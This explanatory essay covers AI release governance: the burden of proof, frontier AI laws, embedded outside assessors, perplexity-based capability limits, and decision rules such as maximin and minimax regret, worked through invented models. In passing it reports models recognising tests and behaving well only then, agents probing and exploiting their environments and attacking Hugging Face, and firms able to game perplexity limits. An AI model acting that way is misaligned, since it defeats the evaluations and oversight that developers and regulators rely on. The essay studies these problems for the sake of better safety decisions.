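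A more basic objection is that the rule assumes its own conclusion. Its supporters put the burden on developers because they think AI is dangerous, but the evidence is supposed to establish whether it is. If governments had demanded proof of safety for every earlier technology, they would have blocked or delayed many beneficial ones. Edward Jenner couldn't have explained why his smallpox vaccine worked, let alone shown that it met a modern safety standard. Even drug regulation, the usual model for the rule, has kept safe and effective medicines from people who needed them.

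These are serious objections, but the last is much weaker if the burden of proof shifts in two stages. Critics of a new technology would first have to show that it could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If they did, the maker of each product would have to show that it was safe enough. Most past technologies would not have reached the second stage. Nuclear weapons would have, and nobody should have had to wait for an explosion before asking their makers to show that they wouldn't go off by accident.

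AI has probably passed the first stage. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and several firms' models have since broken into other organisations' computers. But this reasoning justifies the burden only for models that could pose one of the plausible dangers, not for a small developer's spelling checker.

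A simpler answer to the objection that the rule would ban everything is to ask for evidence instead of proof and to state how much is enough. A regulator might require Heron's developer to use a larger trial to rule out an improvement of more than 10 percentage points, and to let outsiders attack the filter for a month. Heron could pass or fail these tests. Some risk would remain, as it does when a regulator approves a drug.

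How strict a "burden of evidence" is depends on what evidence the regulator accepts. If a report that testers had tried the usual tricks and found no way around the filter were enough, almost any model could pass. Regulators would also have to choose which evidence matters while researchers disagree about it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) says that rules written before people understand the risks may be badly designed, but that a mature understanding could take decades, and waiting that long could mean tolerating a lot of danger. It suggests adopting early versions of safety practices and improving them through use.

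### What the laws require before a release

American lawmakers have started by requiring disclosure. As of December 2026, neither Congress nor the three states with the best-known laws on frontier AI required a developer to convince an official that a model was safe before releasing it. European rules go further, but developers still judge their own evidence of safety.

| Law | Must the developer show safety before release? | What it must publish or report | Can an official stop a release? |
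|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | It gives no official power to approve or refuse a launch |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | It has no approval step |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | No, but annual independent audits begin in 2028 | Much the same as in California | It has no approval step |
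| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes, but the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | A report on the model to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but doesn't approve it first |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | In part, through a duty of reasonable care | A safety protocol, audits and incidents | A court could have ordered a halt |

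SB 53's main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer must publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" releasing it. Heron's developer could therefore publish a report describing its inconclusive trial and release the model at the same time.

SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models, which usually gets less scrutiny. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office has no power to approve or refuse the use.

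SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their safety frameworks as well as publish them, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so it can bind a firm more tightly than a typical disclosure law. If Heron's developer had promised to hold back any model whose danger it couldn't rule out, it could break the law by releasing Heron. But it could also change the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Firms therefore have a reason to promise less, because California enforces whatever burden of proof they accept.

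OpenAI keeps some of its promises outside its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If only the compliance document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the state might be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the halt at the Critical threshold.

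New York came closer to regulating releases directly. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

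Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might discover that a firm's safety process is weak. But the audits aren't tied to model releases, so a firm could release several models between audits.

At the federal level, developers have made promises instead. Several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

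The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions to put the burden of proof for a release on the developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, shows how a firm could comply. The firm would assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and develop, release or use a model only if it judged those risks acceptable. It would add a larger safety margin the less certain it was, so doubt would count against release. For its most capable models, it would repeat the full assessment at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

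But the firm also defines acceptable risk. The AI Office gets a report on the model, but the firm can launch without the Office's approval, whereas a British offshore operator can't proceed until the regulator accepts its safety case. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign still have to meet the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

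### "Reasonable care" and the bill California rejected

SB 1047 would have regulated releases through reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. Under this standard, a developer must take the care that a sensible developer would have taken in the same situation. Compliance depends on how carefully the firm acted, whether or not an accident followed.

American judges sometimes explain the standard with a formula. A firm is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

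cost of precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Heron's $3 million filter passes this test if the chance of an accident is above 0.06%. But the formula requires a probability that nobody knows, so courts usually ask instead what other careful firms did, what warnings the firm had, and whether it followed its own procedures.

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to assess whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. They could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators weakened this to reasonable care in August 2024.

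The bill would have split the burden of proof. The developer would have had to produce an assessment before release, but in court the state attorney general would have had to prove that the developer had been careless. In an inconclusive case like Heron's, the developer might well have gone ahead with the release and won in court.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that analysts expected him to view SB 53 more favorably because it replaced engineering mandates with disclosure. The introductory findings of *California SB 53* (2025) still state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the act doesn't make this a duty. People harmed by a model can still sue for ordinary negligence, but they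 carry the burden of proof.

### Outside assessors can look and publish, but not block

No American official has to approve a launch, so the closest thing to an independent check is a review by assessors the firms invite in. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such assessors access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.

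Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the firm they assess. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

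Redactions can leave readers with conclusions they can't check. When METR published its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

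A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that withholding the information made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason to keep the report from the public but not from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

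OpenAI chose four assessors for a first round of narrower projects, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess claims that support a safety case, such as the claim that training hasn't encouraged models to undermine human control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.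 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The fourth assessor, Transluce, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce discloses in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it doesn't have access comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI must approve its staff, and that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Those are the models that worry many employees most. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those about internal models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the work.

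Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

None of the published terms lets an assessor block a release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't act as a bank supervisor does, because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, since METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. That is a fair concern, though METR has publicly rejected some of Anthropic's evidence. The lack of authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish its objections, without a bank supervisor's legal power to order changes.

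*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the assessor Apollo Research, warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A firm could give the findings weight by promising not to release a model until an assessor had accepted its safety case. The assessor's doubts would then be enough to delay the launch, whereas at present the firm can go ahead even if the assessor can't reach a conclusion.

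### A proposal for limits that every firm must justify passing

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI firms agree on limits to how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a firm would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two men want shared rules so that cautious firms aren't left behind.

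OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition between firms as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, so its proposal is closer to an industry-wide default-hold rule, applied at each limit, than to an end to development. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a firm that broke the rules. They suggested only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The developer would bear the burden of proof, but the standard of proof and who would judge whether it had been met are still undecided.

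They would measure progress by perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen and gives a probability to each word before reading it. If the words that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

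perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive because it gives one number for any language model and doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

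Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A firm near a limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text, and it could probably do this without making the model less able to write software or break into a network.

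Kaplan also warned that the measure would push firms towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a firm could keep making its models more capable while staying within the limit. OpenAI's agents learned to probe and exploit their surroundings during this kind of training, before they attacked Hugging Face. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore encourage firms to do more of the training that most needs safeguards, without requiring them to show that the safeguards work.

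## Which decision rules hold up when no probability is available?

Even if a law put the burden of proof on developers, someone would still have to decide what to do with a model when the evidence for its safety is incomplete. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked out several rules for choosing between options without knowing the odds. Some need only a rough limit on the probability of harm, and others need no probability at all.

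### One model, three options

Plover is an invented model, the successor to Heron. Its developer can launch it now, give it to a small group of users first, or hold it for three months of testing. Plover is either safe or severely harmful, and nobody knows which. The scores in the table, also invented, count harm to outsiders as well as to the firm.

| Option | Score if Plover is safe | Score if Plover is severely harmful |
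|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −10,000 |
| Staged release | 70 | −1,000 |
| Hold and test | 40 | −100 |

The scores for holding depend on the assumption that the tests give the right answer. If Plover is safe, the firm launches it three months late and loses 60 of the 100 points. If Plover is harmful, the firm cancels it and loses 100 points.

If the firm knew the probability of severe harm, p, it could calculate each option's expected value, the average of its two scores weighted by how likely they are:

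launch now = 100 − 10,100p

staged release = 70 − 1,070p

hold and test = 40 − 140p

Launching has the highest expected value when p is below about 0.33%. Staged release is best from there to about 3.2%, and holding is best above that.

People who disagree about p can therefore still agree about Plover, as they could about Heron's filter. The launch team needs only a good reason to believe that the chance is below 0.33%, not a precise estimate of it.

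In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis for regulators who have no probabilities but know the limits of the possible benefits. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worthwhile wherever in that range the true figure falls. The method is less decisive when the range includes a break-even point. If Plover's developer knows only that p is between 0.1% and 5%, any of the three options could be the best.

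The break-even points also depend on the scores, which may be as hard to estimate as the probability. If a harmful launch scored −100,000 instead of −10,000, launching would be best only if the probability of harm were below about 0.03%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly.

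### Choosing without any probability

Sunstein rejects as arbitrary the approach of treating both possibilities as equally likely when a firm has no idea of the odds. This approach would put the chance of severe harm at 50% just because two possibilities are listed.

Two better-known rules use no probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst score is highest. Minimax regret first calculates the regret of each option, which is the difference between its score and the best score the firm could have had in the same circumstances. It then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. For example, if Plover is harmful, launching scores −10,000 and holding would have scored −100, so the regret of launching is 9,900.

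| Option | Worst score | Regret if safe | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | −10,000 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Staged release | −1,000 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Hold and test | −100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Both rules favour holding Plover. They can disagree, because maximin depends only on each option's worst outcome, while minimax regret also counts missed benefits. Suppose a three-month delay would nearly bankrupt the developer, so that holding a safe Plover scored −900. Maximin would still favour holding, since −900 is better than the −1,000 that a staged release could score. But the regret of holding a safe Plover would be 1,000, more than the largest regret of a staged release, so minimax regret would favour the staged release.

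It isn't obvious whether minimax regret or maximin is the more cautious rule, and philosophers and economists have defended each as the right form of precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a dying lake that a chemical might save. The chemical would also harm the animals that drink the water, and it might prove useless or unnecessary. Minimax regret favours adding it, because without it the lake might die when it could have been saved. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because adding the chemical could lead to the worst outcome, a dead lake and poisoned animals.

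A firm can also mix its options. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that when a planner can give a treatment to part of a population, minimax regret favours splitting people between treatments. This limits the damage from both possible mistakes. If Plover's harm were proportional to its number of users, the rule would favour giving it to about 0.6% of customers and making the rest wait. At that share, regret is just under 60 points whether Plover is safe or harmful.

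That reasoning works for a drug whose side effects harm only the patients who take it, but much less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single user among the 0.6% could do most of the damage. Releasing such a model in stages reduces the risk only if the firm chooses users it has reason to trust.

### The worst probability in a range

Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is, so it would favour holding Plover even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. *Certified Decisions* (2025) points out that people who care only about the worst case, and who face enough uncertainty, will always choose the safe default. Evidence that makes harm less likely without ruling it out can't change their minds.

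Firms usually know a little more than that. If Plover's developer can establish a range for p, it can calculate each option's expected value at the least favourable probability in that range, then choose the option with the highest result. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes this as deciding "as if the probabilities are unfavorable" when nobody can assign exact ones.

All three options score worst at the upper end of the probability range. If the upper end is 2%, staged release scores highest with 48.6 points, against 37.2 for holding and −102 for launching. If it is 5%, holding scores highest with 33 points, against 16.5 for staged release and −405 for launching.

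This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, the firm holds Plover back until someone provides evidence that lowers the upper end to 3.2%, which would justify a staged release, or to 0.33%, which would justify a launch. Using the lower end instead would put the burden on the worried staff, as default-deploy did with the die with three unseen faces.

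The weakness is that only the upper end of the range affects the decision. A range from 0.01% to 5% leads to the same decision as one from 4.9% to 5%, although the first leaves open that Plover is almost certainly safe. Staff who want a hold therefore have a reason to argue for a wide range, so the firm needs a standard for deciding which estimates to include.

### When a rival can cause harm during the delay

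The table so far leaves out the danger of waiting. Suppose Plover is safe, but while its developer holds it back, criminals use a rival's model to attack hospitals and power grids. Plover could have helped defenders find the security flaws first.

| Option | Score if a rival's model causes harm | Worst of all three scores | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | −500 | −10,000 | 9,900 |
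| Staged release | −800 | −1,000 | 900 |
| Hold and test | −12,000 | −12,000 | 11,500 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both favour staged release, and holding is the worst option under either rule, though nobody has shown that such an attack is likely. An opponent of the hold only had to add a column to get this result. An opponent of staged release could reply with a fourth column, in which thieves steal Plover from one of its first users.

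Adding the new column can also change which option has the higher expected value. At a 5% chance that Plover is harmful, holding was clearly better than a staged release, but staged release is better if the chance of the rival scenario is above about 0.15%. Few people could say confidently whether that chance is 0.1% or 0.2%.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that the chosen action can change markedly with the list of possibilities, even if the options, values and decision rule stay the same. They write that a person can get the list wrong by being unjustifiably certain and leaving out real possibilities, or by ignoring credible information and including far too many. They offer no formula for telling which possibilities are credible.

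Rules that need no probabilities therefore shift the burden of proof to the question of what belongs on the list. The fairest approach is to ask for similar evidence for every column. If Plover's safety team has an inconclusive laboratory trial and a filter that testers have broken once, people who make the competition argument should have to show that a rival is close to releasing such a model, that attackers would probably use it, and that Plover would reach enough defenders in time to make a difference.

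### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious danger should not be an excuse for ignoring it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Scientists, lawyers and activists issued a stronger version after a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin. It calls for precautions even before cause and effect are fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

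Sunstein (2003) makes the best-known objection to the strong version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He thinks this version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A principle that forbids creating risks therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein suspects that people find the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks.

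Plover illustrates both the principle's appeal and Sunstein's objection. With two columns, holding is the clear choice under the principle because it is the only option that can't lead to a severe loss. With the third column added, launching, staged release and holding could each end in serious harm, so a firm that took the strong version literally couldn't choose any of them.

Defenders reply that almost nobody proposes a principle that applies to every risk, however small, and that the dangers on each side are seldom equal. This is a good answer for Plover, where the worst outcome of a staged release is a tenth as bad as the worst outcome of a launch and a twelfth as bad as that of a hold. But it replaces the simple instruction to avoid danger with a comparison of worst cases, which is the maximin rule again.

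The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad rule in general. Building on John Rawls, he proposed four conditions in 2006 under which it is reasonable, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. People must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and the dangers they consider must be realistic.

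Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles, which Sunstein's later article quotes. In the first you either win $100 or get shot, and in the second you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, taking the second gamble is sensible, because an extra $50 matters so little compared with being shot.

With only two columns, Plover plausibly meets three of the conditions. Nobody has a reliable probability, a score of −10,000 is presumably unacceptable, and the tests make the danger realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A three-month delay loses 60 points if Plover is safe, which is little compared with the possible harm, so outsiders who would suffer that harm might think the points hardly matter. A hospital that needs Plover, or a firm running out of money, would disagree. A permanent ban would be much harder to justify on these grounds.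 Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

He also suspects that the conditions make the rule trivial, since everyone agrees that people should avoid a possible catastrophe when they would give up almost nothing by doing so. That seems too harsh for release decisions. Briefly delaying the GPT-4o update would have met the condition about gains fairly well, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

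With the third column, holding no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. Gardiner's rule could then support a staged release, but only if a score of −1,000 is acceptable. If it isn't, none of the options is safe enough to satisfy the rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and instead proposes a collection of cautious practices like those used in navigation.

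The least controversial condition is that the dangers be realistic. Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, notes that scholars of the principle seem to agree on it, though they disagree on other points. But to apply it, someone has to separate realistic dangers from far-fetched ones without probabilities, which is also the hardest part of deciding what belongs in Plover's table.

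In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) applies maximin to AI in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to disregard estimates of extinction risk. Tokson points out that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without precise odds. In his view, adopting a rule that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until the rule's costs and benefits can be quantified. He is right that missing numbers don't by themselves justify doing nothing. But maximin supports a regulation only if its worst outcome is at least as good as the worst outcome of every alternative, and that has to be shown for each proposal.

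*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, and compares the harm from wrongly continuing with the harm from wrongly halting. Wrongly continuing would lead to human extinction. A country that wrongly halted would lose benefits in medicine, science and the economy, and might fall behind countries that didn't sign or didn't comply. Given these outcomes, maximin clearly favours the treaty. Someone who believed that falling behind could lead to a nuclear war would list different outcomes and might reach the opposite conclusion.

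### When waiting is worth its cost

A simple comparison of outcomes can miss the value of waiting, which is that the firm may learn something before it makes a decision it can't reverse. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this point about developing a wilderness. A government that preserves the land now can still build on it later, but if it builds now, it can't restore the wilderness after discovering how much people valued it. Preserving the land is therefore worth more than it would be if nobody expected to learn anything. Economists call this extra worth quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

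On Plover's scores, holding is worth 33 points at a 5% chance of harm because the firm will know after three months whether to launch or cancel. If the firm learned nothing from the tests, it would face the same choice again after losing 60 points, and its best option would be a late staged release, worth −43.5. Learning is therefore worth 76.5 points. If the tests will either settle the question or reveal nothing, holding beats an immediate staged release only if the chance of settling it is above about 78%.

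The argument also assumes that the information will arrive while the firm waits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher meant learning that comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. A firm can run laboratory tests on a model it is holding back, but it may have to give the model to some customers to learn how they misuse it. In that case, the value of learning can favour a small release over holding the model back.

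*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of how businesses adopt AI, finds that greater uncertainty can make both waiting and a limited trial more valuable without changing the value of full deployment. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain or lose 10 points. Committing to it is worth nothing on average, but a trial that costs 3 points and reveals the outcome is worth 2, because the firm continues only if the outcome is good. If the possible gain or loss were 100 points, committing would still be worth nothing on average, but the same trial would be worth 47.

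This result depends on the trial having a limited downside. A staged release of Plover meets that condition only if the firm can withdraw access in time and the first users can't steal the model or do irreparable damage with it.

### Choosing what does tolerably well in many futures

Robust decision making tests each option in many possible futures. Planners look for an option that performs acceptably in most of them, rather than the best option for the most likely one, and then study the futures in which it fails. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the method is common in climate and disaster planning, but that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

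Plover's developer could try a small version with four chances that Plover is harmful (0.1%, 1%, 3% and 10%) and three chances of the rival scenario (zero, 0.1% and 1%), which makes 12 futures. For each future, the firm would calculate every option's expected value and compare it with that of the best option.

| Option | Futures in which it comes within 25 points of the best | Largest shortfall |
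|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 3 of 12 | 936 |
| Staged release | 10 of 12 | 63 |
| Hold and test | 5 of 12 | 164 |

Staged release is the most robust option. It does badly only when Plover has a 10% chance of being harmful and the rival scenario has a chance of 0.1% or less. The firm should therefore look hard for evidence that the chance of harm is nearer 10% than 3%. It can largely ignore the difference between 0.1% and 1%, at least until it considers a full launch.

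The count of 10 out of 12 isn't a probability, because nobody has shown that the futures are equally likely. A safety team could make holding look better by adding futures in which Plover is dangerous. Climate scientists have a partial answer, because several dozen research groups have modelled the same climate. Manski recommends treating every credible model as possibly correct instead of averaging them into one forecast, and he and two colleagues have used minimax regret in this way to choose climate policies. AI firms have no comparable set of models of how a release might lead to a catastrophe, so they would have to rely much more on judgement.

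Even so, the method discourages plans that work only if one forecast is right. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that firms' scaling policies control their own releases well but adapt poorly when their assumptions fail. Testing those policies in scenarios where a safeguard breaks or a rival behaves unexpectedly would expose some of that weakness.

### What 900 successful tests can show

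Testing can sometimes supply the bound that break-even analysis needs. If a model has a probability f of failing in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

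The firm needs about 900 trials without a failure to reach a bound of 0.33%, the level at which launching Plover becomes the best option. It needs a little over 90 to reach a bound of 3.2%, which would justify a staged release. One failure in the 900 trials would raise the bound to about 0.53%, too high to justify a full launch.

The 900 trials support a launch only if each one represents an entire release. If each trial covers only one of a release's many tasks, the developer needs far more. Suppose Plover will perform 1,000 dangerous tasks and a failure in any one would cause the severe harm. The failure rate per task would then have to be about 1,000 times lower, which would take roughly 900,000 trials to establish.

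The trials must also resemble real use, and they don't if the model recognises them as tests. If Plover recognised 80% of its tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and always behaved well in those, only about 180 of the 900 trials would show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The bound would rise from 0.33% to about 1.7%, which is low enough for a staged release but not for a launch. If Plover recognised every test, no number of trials would give a useful bound.

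Dominitz and Manski study the same problem in surveys. In July 2025, only 67.1% of households contacted for the US Current Population Survey responded. Contacting twice as many at the same response rate would make the results more precise, but officials would still know nothing about the third that don't respond. Likewise, more tests of the same kind can't show what a model does when it detects no monitoring. Testers need evidence from other sources, such as monitoring real use or examining the model's internal workings.

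Unreliable tests also weaken the case for a hold. The score of −100 for holding a harmful Plover applies only if the tests catch it. If they wrongly cleared it, the firm would launch it three months late and score −10,060, so a staged release would be the maximin choice even without the rival scenario. At a 5% chance of harm, holding has a higher expected value than a staged release only if the tests would catch a harmful Plover at least about 97% of the time.

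A firm that has no probability for a risk still shouldn't ignore its test results. According to *Learning Against Nature* (2026), maximin can lead it to do so, because in the worst case the data are worthless. Minimax regret gives the firm a reason to use the data, because it also counts the loss from ignoring data that would have been informative.

### Rules a firm could write down

A firm could put an end date on every hold. Plover's developer might hold it for three months and then require anyone who wants an extension to name the test that needs more time. This follows from option value, since a hold is worth the delay only while the firm is learning. If each extra month loses another 20 points when Plover is safe, and the chance of harm is 5%, the advantage of holding over a staged release disappears before the end of the fourth month.

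An end date on a hold lets the launch team win by waiting. If the tests are still inconclusive after three months, the burden of proof moves to the worried staff, who have to justify every further week even though there is no new evidence that Plover is safe. The firm can reduce this problem by deciding that an expired hold leads to a staged release instead of a full launch.

Taking reversible steps first has the broadest support of any rule in the Plover example. Staged release does best under maximin and minimax regret once the table includes the rival, and it is the most robust option across the 12 futures. It is also useful after a hold, because it limits the damage if the tests wrongly cleared the model.

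But a series of small steps can add up to a large risk that nobody has approved. If a firm widens access ten times, and each step carries a separate 0.3% chance of severe harm, every step falls below the 0.33% at which launching seemed acceptable, but the total chance is about 3%. The firm needs a limit for the whole series as well as for each step. Some steps also look reversible but aren't, because closing a user's account doesn't remove what the user has already learned about building a weapon.

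A firm can also state in advance what evidence would end a hold, as Heron's developer could. For Plover, that evidence might be 900 realistic trials without a failure before a full launch.

A fixed standard will still hold back some models that are safe enough. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well below the limit, would have about a 59% chance of failing at least once in 900 trials. The firm could instead allow one failure in about 1,430 trials, which gives the same 95% confidence and reduces that model's chance of being held back to about 42%. But testing would take over 50% longer, and the hold might expire before it finished.
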